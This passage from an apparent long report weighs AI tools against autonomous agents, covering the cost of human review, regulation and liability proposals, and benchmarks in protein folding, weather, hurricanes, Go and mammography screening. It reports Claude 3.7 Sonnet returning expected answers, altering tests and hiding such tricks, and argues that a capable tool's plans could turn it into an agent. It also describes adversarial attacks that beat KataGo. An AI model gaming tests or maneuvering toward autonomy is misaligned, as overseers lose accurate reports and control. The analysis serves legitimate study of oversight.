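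The gap between a 9-fold and a 100-fold gain is smaller in practice for a firm with many such tasks. It can hire several reviewers to work in parallel, so one reviewer's time no longer limits its output, although it still pays for every hour. It could also review only one task in ten, which cuts the average to 12 minutes per task and raises the gain to 50-fold.

Waiting for a person is unworkable only where an answer loses its value almost at once, as in high-frequency trading. Gwern argues that no firm in that business could stay profitable with many people in the loop, so people struggle to find a fault and step in before the losses mount. He mentions Knight Capital, which lost hundreds of millions of dollars in under an hour in 2012 when its trading software malfunctioned. He saw similar pressure to use fewer people in drone warfare, where the US Air Force had trouble recruiting enough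 pilots to oversee its aircraft.

He also thinks that the person in the loop eventually contributes little. In advanced chess, a person and a chess program play as a team. Grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders, but later players mainly picked among the program's suggestions. Gwern says that from about 2007, wins increasingly came from mistakes by the opposing human, some as trivial as a slip of the mouse. Chess suits his argument unusually well because everything that matters is on the board. In medicine, a doctor who reviews a program's diagnosis may have information the program lacks, such as that the patient has stopped taking a drug. His other example is that human error now causes most airline accidents, but accident records leave out the crashes that pilots prevented.

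### What a mistake costs

The speed calculation leaves out the errors that review prevents. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the hour of review costs $50 and cuts the chance of a serious error from 2 per cent to 0.5 per cent. Over 100 tasks, review costs $5,000 and prevents 1.5 serious errors on average, or about $3,300 per error prevented. Dropping the review therefore saves money only if a serious error costs less than about $3,300.

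Tagging photographs, suggesting songs, drafting advertisements and sorting routine customer emails would mostly fall below that line. Prescribing drugs, filing court documents, approving the design of a bridge and moving a company's money would fall well above it. Software falls on both sides, since a bug in an internal prototype may waste an afternoon, but the same bug in a payment system could cost millions.

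Delay raises the threshold at which review is worthwhile. If waiting for the reviewer also loses $25 of business per task, the threshold becomes $5,000. In high-frequency trading, waiting makes the trade worthless, so firms skip review even though a single error can ruin them.

The threshold can also rise because reviewers get worse. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that long use of AI wears down the skills that oversight requires. If an out-of-practice reviewer cuts the error rate only from 2 per cent to 1.5 per cent, the threshold in the example rises from about $3,300 to $10,000. A firm could then reasonably drop a review that was worth keeping a few years earlier. Mitchell and colleagues want developers to design agents that keep overseers in practice, and to give this the same priority as the agents' capability.

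A firm also counts only the losses it bears. Suppose an error does $20,000 of damage, of which the firm pays $2,000 and its customers pay the rest. Review then saves the firm an average of $30 per task but costs $50, so the firm drops it, even though it would have prevented $300 of expected damage per task. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts this outcome on a large scale. As AI makes work cheap, checking the work becomes the scarce resource, and releasing unchecked work becomes "privately rational". This result comes from an economic model, which shows how the incentive could arise but not how often firms will act on it.

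### Choosing data and computation

Gwern uses the word "action" broadly in his argument about learning, to include any choice a system makes about its own learning or reasoning. A neural network can choose which parts of an input to focus on and how long to compute before answering. In training, a system can choose which examples to learn from, and one program can choose the design of another. A system can also act on the outside world and learn from what happens.

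A system that chooses its own examples can learn from far fewer of them. Suppose a chemical kills cells in a dish above some dose between 0 and 1,000 milligrams, and each test shows only whether one dose is deadly. A system given results for random doses needs roughly 1,000 tests to locate the threshold to within a milligram. A system that picks the doses needs only about 10, because it can test 500 first, then 250 or 750, and keep halving the range. Gwern cites a general result for a toy problem of this kind, in which choosing examples reduces the number needed from the order of 1/ε to the order of log(1/ε), where ε is the allowed error.

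Records of expert work also have gaps, because experts avoid the worst mistakes. Go programs that had learned only from human games could respond badly to strategies so poor that nobody in the records had tried them. AlphaGo first learned to predict human moves, then went from professional to superhuman level by playing against itself. Similarly, a robot arm that moves at random almost never grips anything, so a record of its movements would contain few if any successes to learn from. The robot has to try its best guess, see what happens and try again.

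But most of these choices are compatible with tool mode. A program can concentrate on part of a scan, compute for longer on a hard case and select its own training examples, then hand its answer to a person and stop. AlphaGo played against itself entirely inside a computer. Tool mode becomes a problem only when a system has to learn by acting on the world, for example by running chemistry experiments. Even then, a person could approve each experiment, as Karnofsky suggested. This would slow the work, so the objection would again be about speed rather than learning.

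Gwern's commercial examples are harder to answer. YouTube's recommender once predicted which video a viewer would watch next. Its engineers then used reinforcement learning, which trains a system on the rewards that follow from its choices, to account for the later effects of each suggestion. One of them called the change YouTube's largest single launch improvement in two years. Gwern suspects that Google Maps, Karnofsky's model of a tool, has a similar history. If Google tests versions of the software on its users and keeps those that increase use, the software is learning from its effects on drivers, and Gwern calls it a "secret agent". Drivers still choose whether to follow each route, but this approval step gives little protection when the company selects its software by how people respond. Bengio's training rule forbids that kind of selection.

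### A short proof and its conditions

Gwern also offers what he calls a trivial proof that an agent can always match or exceed a tool. An agent can turn itself into a tool by taking no action except to communicate. Where acting doesn't help, it does as well as the tool, and where acting does help, it can do better. In symbols, let T be the set of strategies open to the tool, A the larger set open to the agent, and V(*s*) the value of strategy *s*. Then

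max V(*s*) over A ≥ max V(*s*) over T,

because every strategy in T is also in A.

The inequality is true, but it compares the best possible strategies, while a real system uses the one it has learned. Gwern therefore attaches two conditions. The agent needs enough data to learn to stop acting where action doesn't help, and it must look far enough ahead for the benefits of exploring to outweigh the losses. A medical agent might have to give many harmful treatments before it learned that it should only have advised, and no hospital would allow that. He also grants that the proof shows only that the agent is at least as good, so someone could accept it and still believe that agents and tools are equally intelligent.

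V also has to be what people actually want, but developers train systems on a measurable substitute, and his conditions do not cover this gap. Suppose a company scores a customer-service system by the number of complaints it closes. In tool mode the system drafts replies, and an employee would notice a useless one. In agent mode the extra strategies in A can include closing complaints without solving them, which raises the score without raising V and makes the service worse. The proof also compares two machines, whereas the real alternative to an agent is usually a tool used by a person who knows things the tool does not.

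### How a tool could become an agent

Armstrong, who had doubted in 2012 that people could judge a powerful tool's plans, later argued that such plans might include freeing the tool. *Tools want to become agents* (2014) describes a tool that must find the best plan for some goal using its owner's resources, such as money, energy and influence. The tool is also one of those resources, and if it is very capable, the best plan for almost any goal may be to turn it into an agent with that goal. This need not be explicit in the plan. The plan might turn the tool into an agent as a by-product, or arrange for people to consult the tool constantly and always follow its advice.

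A commenter objected that a tool told to do some finite thing and stop would not create an agent, because an agent would not stop. Armstrong replied that telling a tool to suggest a plan and stop does not restrict what the plan contains. He had already called his argument "somewhat weaker" than one he had made earlier. He accepted that the argument was true of a toy example and that the open question was how far it generalised.

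How far this generalises depends largely on which plans the system can express. A route planner's plans consist of roads, so none of them can give the planner more freedom. A language model can propose any plan it can put into words. If a small company asks one how to keep its website running overnight, a sensible answer is to let the model restart the server whenever the server fails. The model needs no hidden motive to suggest this, and the owner may well agree. Another commenter asked how anyone would keep people from making a tool more of an agent when "each little bit seems like a good idea at the time". Tools probably are more likely to gain autonomy in this ordinary way than in the way Armstrong had in mind.

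*From AGI to ASI*, by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), describes this pressure as a general feature of AI development. Human feedback is slow and expensive, in both training and oversight, and this pushes developers towards more autonomy. The researchers accept that high ability is separable from agency in theory, but they expect the most influential systems to be fully autonomous agents, because the economic and practical pressure to reduce oversight will remain. They offer no measurements to support their economic judgement. They also warn that a system that only answers questions is still a limited kind of agent, which acts through text. If its goal is to make accurate predictions over time, it has some incentive to steer its users towards questions with predictable answers.

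Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go further in *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They claim that AIs tend to become more driven and more like agents as companies train them to be more effective, and that engineers cannot get docile tools just by wanting them. One of their examples is Anthropic's language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When asked to write code that would pass certain tests, it occasionally returned the expected answers directly or altered the tests, and users reported that it hid some of these tricks in other files. Neither Anthropic nor the users wanted this, but training had rewarded cheating that nobody caught.

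The example is good evidence that training can produce behaviour nobody requested, but weaker evidence that it produces drive, because a model can take a shortcut during a task without pursuing any goal after the task ends. AlphaFold also became very effective at its task without becoming an agent. The claim is more convincing for long and varied tasks, where success depends on noticing obstacles and finding ways round them. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves write that longer tasks require more initiative. They add that AI companies are building agents on purpose, since customers want them and investors are excited about them, so tools may disappear from some markets even if training does not tend to produce drive.

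### Barak's reply

The computer scientist Boaz Barak, replying to Gwern, did not dispute that agents are useful or that companies will build them, but he sees tools and agents as specialised for different jobs. In his view, most of a system's intelligence comes from training a very large model to make predictions on a fixed body of data, because no other method turns computing power into intelligence as efficiently. He called the resulting model an "intelligence forklift". He estimated that this training used 99.9 per cent of the computation for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT. A light adapter then turned the predictor into a chatbot, and an agent would need a different adapter on much the same model.

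Barak's figure describes a model from 2022, and the balance may shift. Genewein and colleagues suggest that developers who run short of good data could train models on records of the models' own interactions, in simulations or in the real world, which is closer to the kind of learning Gwern favours. But even if Barak is right about where intelligence comes from, his view gives little assurance that AI systems would stay limited, because a light adapter would be as easy to add as Tallinn's master program.

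### Regulation and liability as brakes

Gwern concedes that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow or even stop the adoption of agents, though he thinks the pressure to adopt them will always be there. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give these obstacles much more weight. They expect AI's largest economic effects to take decades. They picture a world in which people and organisations keep control of AI, and controlling it becomes a growing part of many jobs.

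Their later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), lists several things that slow the spread of a new capability. Companies have to build products around it, change how their staff work and satisfy regulators. A hospital that wants to drop a radiologist's sign-off may need a regulator's permission and a new way of handling complaints, so it can't just delete the step as the office in the speed example did. These delays are a good reason to expect autonomy to spread unevenly, but a weaker reason to expect approval steps to last, since a slow process can still end with their removal.

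Liability changes who pays for an error. *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms* (Herbosch, 2025) argues that current law is better prepared for agents than many critics suppose, because today's agents resemble traditional products. In the earlier example, a firm that had to pay the full $20,000 for each serious error would keep the $50 review, which would now save it $300 per task. Liability has this effect only if victims can find out what went wrong and sue over it, which is realistic when a bridge collapses but much less so when thousands of people each receive slightly worse advice.

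### Laws that would favour tools

Aguirre wants governments to make it unattractive to build systems that combine great breadth, competence and autonomy. *How to not build AGI*, another chapter of his essay, proposes a set of rules for this. Companies would report their computation once a model passes 10²⁵ operations in total or 10¹⁸ per second. At least initially, the law would cap models at 10²⁷ operations in total and 10²⁰ per second. Security features in chips could help enforce the rules, for instance by shutting a chip down unless a regulator keeps renewing its licence. Regulators would also license models in tiers, requiring only notification in the lowest tier and quantitative safety guarantees before development in the highest.

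The liability rules bear most directly on tools. The developer of a broad, highly capable and highly autonomous system would face strict liability, which means paying for harm even if nobody was careless. Liability would also be joint and several, so a victim could recover the whole sum from any one of the companies responsible. An appendix to *Keep the Future Human* adds personal liability for executives and board members in cases of gross negligence or wilful misconduct, with criminal penalties for the worst cases. A developer could escape the strict rules by showing that its system is weak, narrow or passive. It would then face only ordinary law, under which a victim usually has to prove fault. A company would therefore save money by keeping its general model passive.

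These rules would have less effect on narrow systems. A mammogram reader that sent out results without a radiologist would still be narrow, so the strict liability would not apply. Aguirre would likewise leave self-driving cars under their existing regulation. Because his plan protects people from a powerful general agent, whether a person must approve an AI system's work in medicine or law would depend on the rules of those fields.

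The caps would also weaken with time, as Aguirre acknowledges. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of performance by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, after five years a model as capable as one at today's cap would need about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below even the reporting threshold. Regulators would have to keep lowering both the cap and the threshold, so the rules would cover more and more companies.

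Kapoor and Narayanan oppose licensing and limits on what companies may release. They argue that controls on nuclear weapons partly worked because enriched uranium is hard to get, and that AI has no equivalent physical bottleneck. Aguirre thinks it does: advanced chips, which very few companies can make. Access to chips limits who can train the largest models, but does little to stop people from using a model once its developer has published it. Kapoor and Narayanan put the gap between the best models and publicly available ones at a few months at most. They would rather make society more resilient, for example by helping hospitals and power grids find their own security holes. But their argument is mainly about criminals misusing AI, and that resilience would not stop a law-abiding company from dropping an approval step to keep up with a rival.

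Keeping tools competitive would also take institutions that pay for them. In *Engineering the future*, Aguirre calls for an Apollo-scale government programme to develop secure chips, scientific tools and ways to prove mathematically that a system has certain properties, such as a working off-switch. He would require a guarantee for any autonomy a tool had, meaning a stated probability of failure and a reason to believe it. He also wants public or non-profit developers whose charters bind them to the public interest. He admits that cures for diseases would arrive later without autonomous general AI, and calls this "a real cost". Because a country that accepted this delay alone could fall behind, his plan needs an agreement that includes at least the United States and China.

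In August 2025 the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes new technologies, published *AI Pathways*, a pair of scenarios, one of which imagines a world that took this course. In that scenario, the Tool AI Pathway, which runs to 2035, people get many of the expected benefits of general AI from controllable systems that assist them and do not act on their own. The Future of Life Institute, in its notes to a podcast about the project, says that this path puts human oversight and democratic control first and involves trade-offs between safety and speed. Foresight presents the scenarios as starting points for criticism and does not claim that either will happen. It worked with the forecasting site Metaculus to publish questions about their main milestones. Aguirre contributed ideas to the project, so the scenario is better read as a development of his proposal than as independent support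 for it.

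## Benchmark comparisons with experts in science, forecasting and games

Aguirre's plan and the Tool AI Pathway both depend on tools being able to do expert work. Researchers in several fields have tested this with benchmarks, in which they fix a question in advance, collect answers from an AI system and from experts or an established method, and score both against what turns out to be true. A good result shows that the system reaches expert level on that output, but not that it could have chosen the question, since the organisers did that. An average score also hides rare failures, and nobody is accountable for a wrong benchmark answer in the way a forecaster is for missing a hurricane.

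### Protein structures

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. AlphaFold predicts the positions of a protein's atoms from the order of its amino acids. Finding these positions by experiment, for instance by firing X-rays at protein crystals, can take years.

Researchers compare protein structure prediction programs in CASP, a blind test held every two years. According to *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*, the organisers use proteins whose structures laboratories have only just solved or are still solving, and entrants have three weeks to submit predictions. The structures haven't been released, so entrants can't look them up. The organisers also choose targets that are mostly harder than a random entry in the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of known structures. The hardest have no detectable relation to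 any known structure, so a program can't simply adapt an existing one.

The main score, which *Implications of AlphaFold2 for crystallographic phasing by molecular replacement* defines, is

GDT_TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4,

where P*ₐ* is the percentage of amino acids whose central carbon atom lies within *a* ångströms of its place in the experimental structure. (An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre.) Suppose a prediction puts 55 per cent of these atoms within 1 ångström, 80 per cent within 2, 90 per cent within 4 and 95 per cent within 8. Its score is the average of the four, which is 80.

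AlphaFold 2 achieved a median score of 92.4 in the 2020 round, which is in the range of experimental structures according to *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction*. On the hardest targets it usually scored above 80 and got most details right, while the next-best entries scored below 60 and got only the overall shape right. The entries were anonymous at first, and Nick Grishin, one of the assessors, said that this group had either nearly solved the problem or cheated.

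AlphaFold was compared with other groups' programs and scored against structures determined by experiment. Nobody works out a full structure by looking at a sequence, so "expert level" here means about as accurate as an experiment, which is a high standard. But the claim that AlphaFold had solved the problem covered only single protein chains. AlphaFold 3, published by DeepMind in 2024, also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. Biologists still decide which protein matters for a disease and what to do once they know its shape. Some crystallographers also use good predicted structures as a starting point for interpreting their X-ray data.

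### Genomes

Most human DNA does not code for proteins, but some of it controls when and where genes are active. *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome* (Avsec, Latysheva and colleagues, 2026) describes a DeepMind model that takes a stretch of a million DNA letters and predicts what laboratory instruments would measure along it. The predictions include how active each gene is, which proteins attach to the DNA and how the cell cuts and joins the RNA copied from it. For human DNA, the model produces 5,930 prediction tracks across 11 kinds of measurement, according to *Multi-layered functional genomics prioritizes candidate effectors and regulatory mechanisms of ankylosing spondylitis*.

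To study a mutation, a researcher runs the model on the ordinary sequence and again with the letter changed, then compares the results. For gene activity, the score is the logarithm of the ratio between the two predictions. A score of zero means no predicted change, and a negative score means a predicted decrease in activity.

AlphaGenome predicts thousands of measurements from a million letters of DNA, which no geneticist could do unaided, so the natural comparisons are with earlier programs and the measurements themselves. It is therefore weaker evidence than AlphaFold about whether narrow AI can match experts. Experts usually want to know whether a mutation explains a patient's illness. The commentary *AlphaGenome* points out that the model estimates how much a mutation changes each measurement but does not sort mutations into those that matter and those that don't. The commentary adds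 that predicting how RNA splicing differs between tissues is still difficult in some contexts.

Researchers who use the model therefore do a good deal of work before and after running it. In the study of ankylosing spondylitis, an inflammatory disease of the spine, they used statistical methods to narrow the candidates to five mutations and ran only those through AlphaGenome. In *AlphaGenome-enabled analysis of non-coding regulatory variants underlying RHD expression with wet-lab validation*, researchers studying the gene behind the Rh-positive blood group chose a cell line in which the gene is active, scored mutations with the model and then tested predictions in the lab. Such tests are necessary because the model could be right about most of the genome and wrong about the one mutation a researcher cares about.

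### Everyday weather

Weather forecasts can be checked against the actual weather every day, and the conventional models used for comparison are very strong. These models start from an "analysis", an estimate of the atmosphere's current state based on observations, and solve physics equations to predict what happens next. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs one of the best, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS). It now also runs the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), which starts from the same kind of analysis but predicts the next state from patterns in past weather.

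A single-forecast version of AIFS became operational in late February 2025, as ECMWF's *Newsletter #187* records, and a version that produces many possible forecasts followed in early July. ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* (2026) puts its errors 5 to 15 per cent below those of the physics-based system in the medium range, for most weather measures at the surface and higher up. ECMWF developed both systems, so it had little reason to favour either in its evaluation. In May 2026 it added AIFS forecasts of waves and snow cover, which it reported were also better than those of the physics-based system.

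In slides about the system's performance, ECMWF listed some odd failures that the average doesn't show, including spurious snowfall and errors in the magnitude of some kinds of extreme weather. A forecaster who knows about the snowfall problem can ignore the false snow, but a program that closed roads automatically would act on it. The AI system also still depends on the conventional one, because it learned from past analyses that combine observations with a physical model. ECMWF expects the quality of those analyses to limit how good the AI system can become.

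### Hurricanes

Hurricane forecasts allow a more direct comparison with people. Every six hours, specialists at the US National Hurricane Center (NHC) compare many models and issue an official forecast of a storm's position and maximum wind speed for up to five days ahead. At the end of the season, the NHC scores these forecasts and the models against its best reconstruction of what each storm did.

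*Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) describes DeepMind's entry, WeatherNext Cyclones. The model takes in two snapshots of the global atmosphere, six hours apart, on a grid with points spaced about 28 km. It predicts the next snapshot, then uses its own prediction as input and repeats the process to forecast up to 15 days ahead. It makes at least 50 such forecasts with random variations, which gives a range of possible storms. For each storm, it predicts the track, the maximum wind and how far strong winds extend from the centre.

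Such a coarse grid blurs a hurricane's strongest winds, so earlier AI models predicted tracks well but made storms too weak. Alet and colleagues therefore trained their model on two sources at once: decades of global weather data, about 20 terabytes, and an expert-edited record of nearly 5,000 past storms, about 10 megabytes. They converted each storm record into extra layers on the weather map that mark the storm's centre and wind speed. The model learned to predict these layers along with the weather, and an ordinary tracking program then read the storm's path and strength from them.

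For each test year, the researchers retrained the model on data that stopped at the end of the year before. Over 2023 and 2024, its average track error five days ahead was 230 km, against 370 km for ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. Three days ahead, its wind-speed error was 3.75 knots smaller than that of a specialised American hurricane model. (A knot is 1.85 km/h.)

These tests compared models with other models. In *Forecast Verification Report*, Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026) scored DeepMind's forecasts and the NHC's official ones on the same storms at the same times during the 2025 season. The table gives the average errors, with distances converted from nautical miles.

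| Ocean and forecast length | Track error, NHC (km) | Track error, DeepMind (km) | Wind error, NHC (knots) | Wind error, DeepMind (knots) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic, 1 day | 58 | 49 | 9.3 | 9.4 |
| Atlantic, 3 days | 151 | 123 | 14.6 | 14.6 |
| Atlantic, 5 days | 312 | 321 | 20.4 | 21.9 |
| Eastern Pacific, 1 day | 51 | 51 | 7.9 | 8.6 |
| Eastern Pacific, 3 days | 97 | 84 | 10.5 | 12.9 |
| Eastern Pacific, 5 days | 207 | 162 | 14.2 | 16.7 |

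The NHC also converts errors into skill, which adjusts for how difficult the season was:

skill = 100 × (*e_b* − *e_f*) / *e_b*.

Here *e_f* is the forecast's error and *e_b* is the error of a simple baseline that uses only the storm's recent motion and the behaviour of past storms. For Atlantic tracks three days ahead, the baseline's error was 544 km, so the official forecast had a skill of about 72 per cent and DeepMind's had a skill of about 77 per cent.

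DeepMind's model was better on most tracks, while the forecasters were better on wind speed in the eastern Pacific at every forecast length. The five-day Atlantic figures rest on only 59 forecasts, many of them for the same storm a few hours apart, so the 9 km gap means little. The 45 km gap in the Pacific is more impressive but rests on only 49 forecasts. The comparison also leaves out the first two Atlantic storms and the first five Pacific ones, because the NHC had no DeepMind forecasts for them.

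The specialists had begun using AI models in late June 2025, so the official forecast was not an independent human judgement either. Copying DeepMind's forecast would have cut their error on three-day Atlantic tracks by about 18 per cent, but raised their error on three-day Pacific wind speeds by about 23 per cent. They probably gave the model too little weight on tracks, which is understandable in its first season, when it had no record in live use. Alet and colleagues calculated the best weight for the model in a blend with the NHC's usual guidance, and found that it was often much larger than an equal share. Adding the model at that weight cut track errors by 28 per cent on average but wind-speed errors by only 6 per cent.

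Sudden strengthening is a particular danger because it leaves people on the coast little time to prepare. Forecasters call a rise of at least 30 knots within a day rapid intensification, and they score predictions of it with

critical success index = hits / (hits + misses + false alarms).

Alet and colleagues' model scored about 0.5, against just under 0.3 for leading operational models. At that score, misses and false alarms together were about as common as correct warnings. The researchers did not compare the model with the NHC's specialists on this index. Cangialosi and colleagues found that the specialists beat the models on it from 2023 to 2025, but DeepMind's model ran live only in the 2025 season.

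The figures for 2026 are preliminary, because the NHC scores forecasts after each season ends. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) gives results up to 6 September, which the former NHC branch chief James Franklin compiled for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific. DeepMind's track errors were as much as 30 per cent smaller than the NHC's at five days, and its wind-speed errors were about the same size. The most accurate wind-speed forecasts came from the NHC's blend of models, which corrects each model for its past errors.

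In October, Hurricane Isaias struck the Florida Panhandle after conventional models had first forecast a track towards Louisiana. *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) reports an early analysis by HurriLab, a forecasting company. Three days ahead, DeepMind's model predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours, while the physics-based ensembles predicted it a day or more too late. One storm is weak evidence, but by Franklin's figures the model's track forecasts were still more accurate than the NHC's over the whole season.

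Some of the people who produced these figures are not independent of DeepMind. Cangialosi, Martinez, Franklin and HurriLab's founder, Wallace Hogsett, co-wrote the DeepMind paper. This matters less than it would in a test that relied on opinion, because the forecasts were public before the storms arrived and anyone can measure the distances.

### Work that remains for the forecaster

Average error also leaves out some of what makes a forecast useful. If a model predicts that a storm will hit one city in the morning, another in the afternoon and the first again at night, officials may order two evacuations when one would have been enough. The NHC's specialists therefore change their forecasts gradually, accepting some loss of accuracy. When Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's track was more accurate overall but jumped around. Franklin thought the official forecast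 settled on the right track sooner.

The specialists also use information about a storm that the model doesn't. Dan Brown, who heads the NHC's operations, told AFP that an algorithm doesn't use live data from aircraft and satellites to work out a storm's current structure. *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (The Straits Times, 2026) carries his comments and reports that the NHC added DeepMind's model to some of its standard blends in 2026. Brown has an interest in the value of his own staff, but the Pacific wind-speed results support him, although the track results don't. The case for keeping specialists in charge of track forecasts now rests more on consistency and on catching unusual failures than on average accuracy.

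Such failures are hard to catch when nobody can see how the model reached its answer. In KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026), the Miami researcher Brian McNoldy says that forecasters like to know why a model is right and that he does not know in this case. Physics-based models are also complex, but a specialist can trace a bad forecast to a cause such as a misplaced area of high pressure.

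Someone must also decide how to act on a forecast. Suppose a town can spend C on preparations that would prevent a loss of L. Preparing is worthwhile on average if the probability of extreme winds is greater than C/L. If preparing costs a thousandth of the possible loss, the town should act when the probability is over 1 in 1,000. With 50 simulated storms, the smallest nonzero probability the town can get by counting is 1 in 50, so it needs many more. Alet and colleagues found that, at this ratio of cost to loss, 1,000 simulations gave more economic value seven days ahead than 50 gave five days ahead. The model supplies the probability, but officials have to estimate C and L, which may include lives, and they answer to the public if they are wrong.

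### Chess and Go

Games are the clearest case of superhuman ability. A chess or Go program takes a position as input and outputs a move. The rules define every legal move, both players can see the whole board, and the result is beyond dispute. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in a 1997 match, and AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world, by four games to one in 2016. Programs have improved greatly since then, and self-play gives them as many practice games as their developers can afford. Human experts still analyse the moves and teach, but nobody needs their help to find better moves.

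However, strong Go programs have a weakness that human players can exploit. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an attacking program trained against KataGo, a free Go program that plays far above human level.

The attacker lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. KataGo did not detect the danger in time, even when it examined up to ten million positions before each move. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the strategy and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

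KataGo's developer tried to repair the weakness by adding positions from such attacks to the program's training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that researchers adapted an earlier attacker to the repaired version from December 2023, and it won 65 per cent of its games. In February 2024, the developer added positions from the new attacks. The researchers then trained another attacker, which captured rings of a slightly different shape and won 56 per cent of its games against the version from May 2024, even though KataGo was searching much more deeply. The repairs helped, since these win rates were lower than those against the original program, but each repair covered the attacks that the developer had seen and left KataGo open to similar ones.

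The researchers note that people can easily find the right moves in these positions. An amateur watching KataGo's board could therefore have prevented some of its worst losses, despite being much weaker at almost everything else in the game. This is a good argument for having a person check a superhuman system, but it would be difficult in practice. The amateur would have to overrule KataGo only in the rare positions where it is wrong, because overruling it more often would make it play worse.

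### What the successes share

All these systems had plenty of data to learn from. AlphaFold drew on the growth of the Protein Data Bank and of genetic sequencing, which *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* credits with much of the earlier progress in the field. ECMWF says it first trained its ensemble system on weather from 1979 to 2022, then refined it on more recent analyses. But the quantity of data was not enough by itself. AI models did not learn how strong hurricanes become from decades of global weather data, because the winds in that data were too weak, and a few megabytes of careful storm records made a large difference. KataGo had an enormous number of practice games, but few of them resembled the attacks.

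They also had a clear score to improve. Alet and colleagues trained their model with the continuous ranked probability score, whose basic form is

CRPS = E|X − *y*| − ½ E|X − X′|,

where *y* is what happened, X and X′ are two independent draws from the forecast, and a lower score is better. Suppose a storm's winds reach 100 knots. A forecast of exactly 90 knots scores 10. A forecast that gives equal chances to 80 and 110 knots has an average error of 15, but the second term subtracts 7.5 for its spread, so it scores 7.5 and beats the confident forecast. On average, a system gets its best score by giving the true probabilities. In fields such as company strategy, people disagree about what counts as a good result, so developers have no comparable score to train a system on.

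Developers could also check the answers fairly soon. Forecasters can compare a hurricane forecast with the actual storm within five days, Go players can see how a move turned out within the same game, and CASP's organisers compare predictions with structures that laboratories have solved. In mathematics, software can check some proofs almost at once. In medicine, a patient's outcome may not be clear for years, and doctors may disagree about the diagnosis in the meantime. A developer can still build a narrow system under those conditions, but will need longer to find out how well it works.

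Proteins and hurricanes have the further advantage that they do not react to predictions. A Go opponent can look for a model's weaknesses and exploit them, as can a fraudster who studies how a bank's software approves payments. High average accuracy is therefore more reassuring in science and weather forecasting than in fields where someone gains by making the system fail.

None of the science and weather systems had to act on the world to learn, which counts against Gwern's argument that tools will fall behind because they cannot gather their own data. But they learned from data that people had already collected, by crystallising proteins and flying aircraft into storms. Alet and colleagues take their results as evidence of the value of long-term investment in records such as the storm archive. In a field without such records, somebody would have to run experiments and record the results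 before a system like AlphaFold could learn from them.

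## Clinical trials of narrow medical AI

Hospitals keep large archives of scans from patients whose diagnoses later became clear, so developers have had plenty of data to train narrow medical systems. The archives also make good benchmarks, and AI often does well on them. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, cites a program that beat 61 per cent of 101 radiologists on scans from nine collections. It also describes a review of 16 studies in which AI beat radiologists in test readings but only matched the decisions radiologists had made in real screening programmes.

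A prospective trial is a harder test. Researchers fix the plan and outcomes in advance, then use the system on patients as they arrive, including those with cataracts or blurred images. Ordinary staff operate it during normal work, and doctors may ignore its output. Researchers can also track what happens to the patients afterward. If they randomly assign patients to AI or usual care, the two groups should differ only by chance and in whether AI was used.

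### Sorting mammograms in Sweden

In European breast screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether AI could identify the scans that need only one radiologist. It randomly assigned 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results, which exclude 19 of the women.

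In the AI group, a commercial program scored each woman's scan from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, one radiologist read scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The program also helped the radiologists spot suspicious areas. In the control group, two radiologists read every scan without AI.

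The table shows the main results converted to rates per 1,000 women. The first row comes from *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, and the second from Gommers and colleagues. The other two rows cover only the first 80,033 women. The recall rates also come from Sánchez, and the reading rates are calculated from counts in ONS Voice, a news site for cancer nurses.

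| Per 1,000 women | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers found between screenings | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Women called back for more tests | 22 | 20 |
| Readings by radiologists | about 1,160 | about 2,080 |

Radiologists using AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women than those working without it, and did 44 per cent less reading. The increase is unlikely to be due to chance, since the 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of detection rates runs from 1.09 to 1.51. Both groups had about 15 false alarms per 1,000 women without cancer.

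A screening programme could find more cancers and still miss the dangerous ones, so the trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers. These are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last screening. The researchers had decided beforehand to call AI "non-inferior" if the data ruled out a rate more than 20 per cent higher than the control group's. The ratio of the AI group's rate to the control group's was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, which narrowly met that standard.

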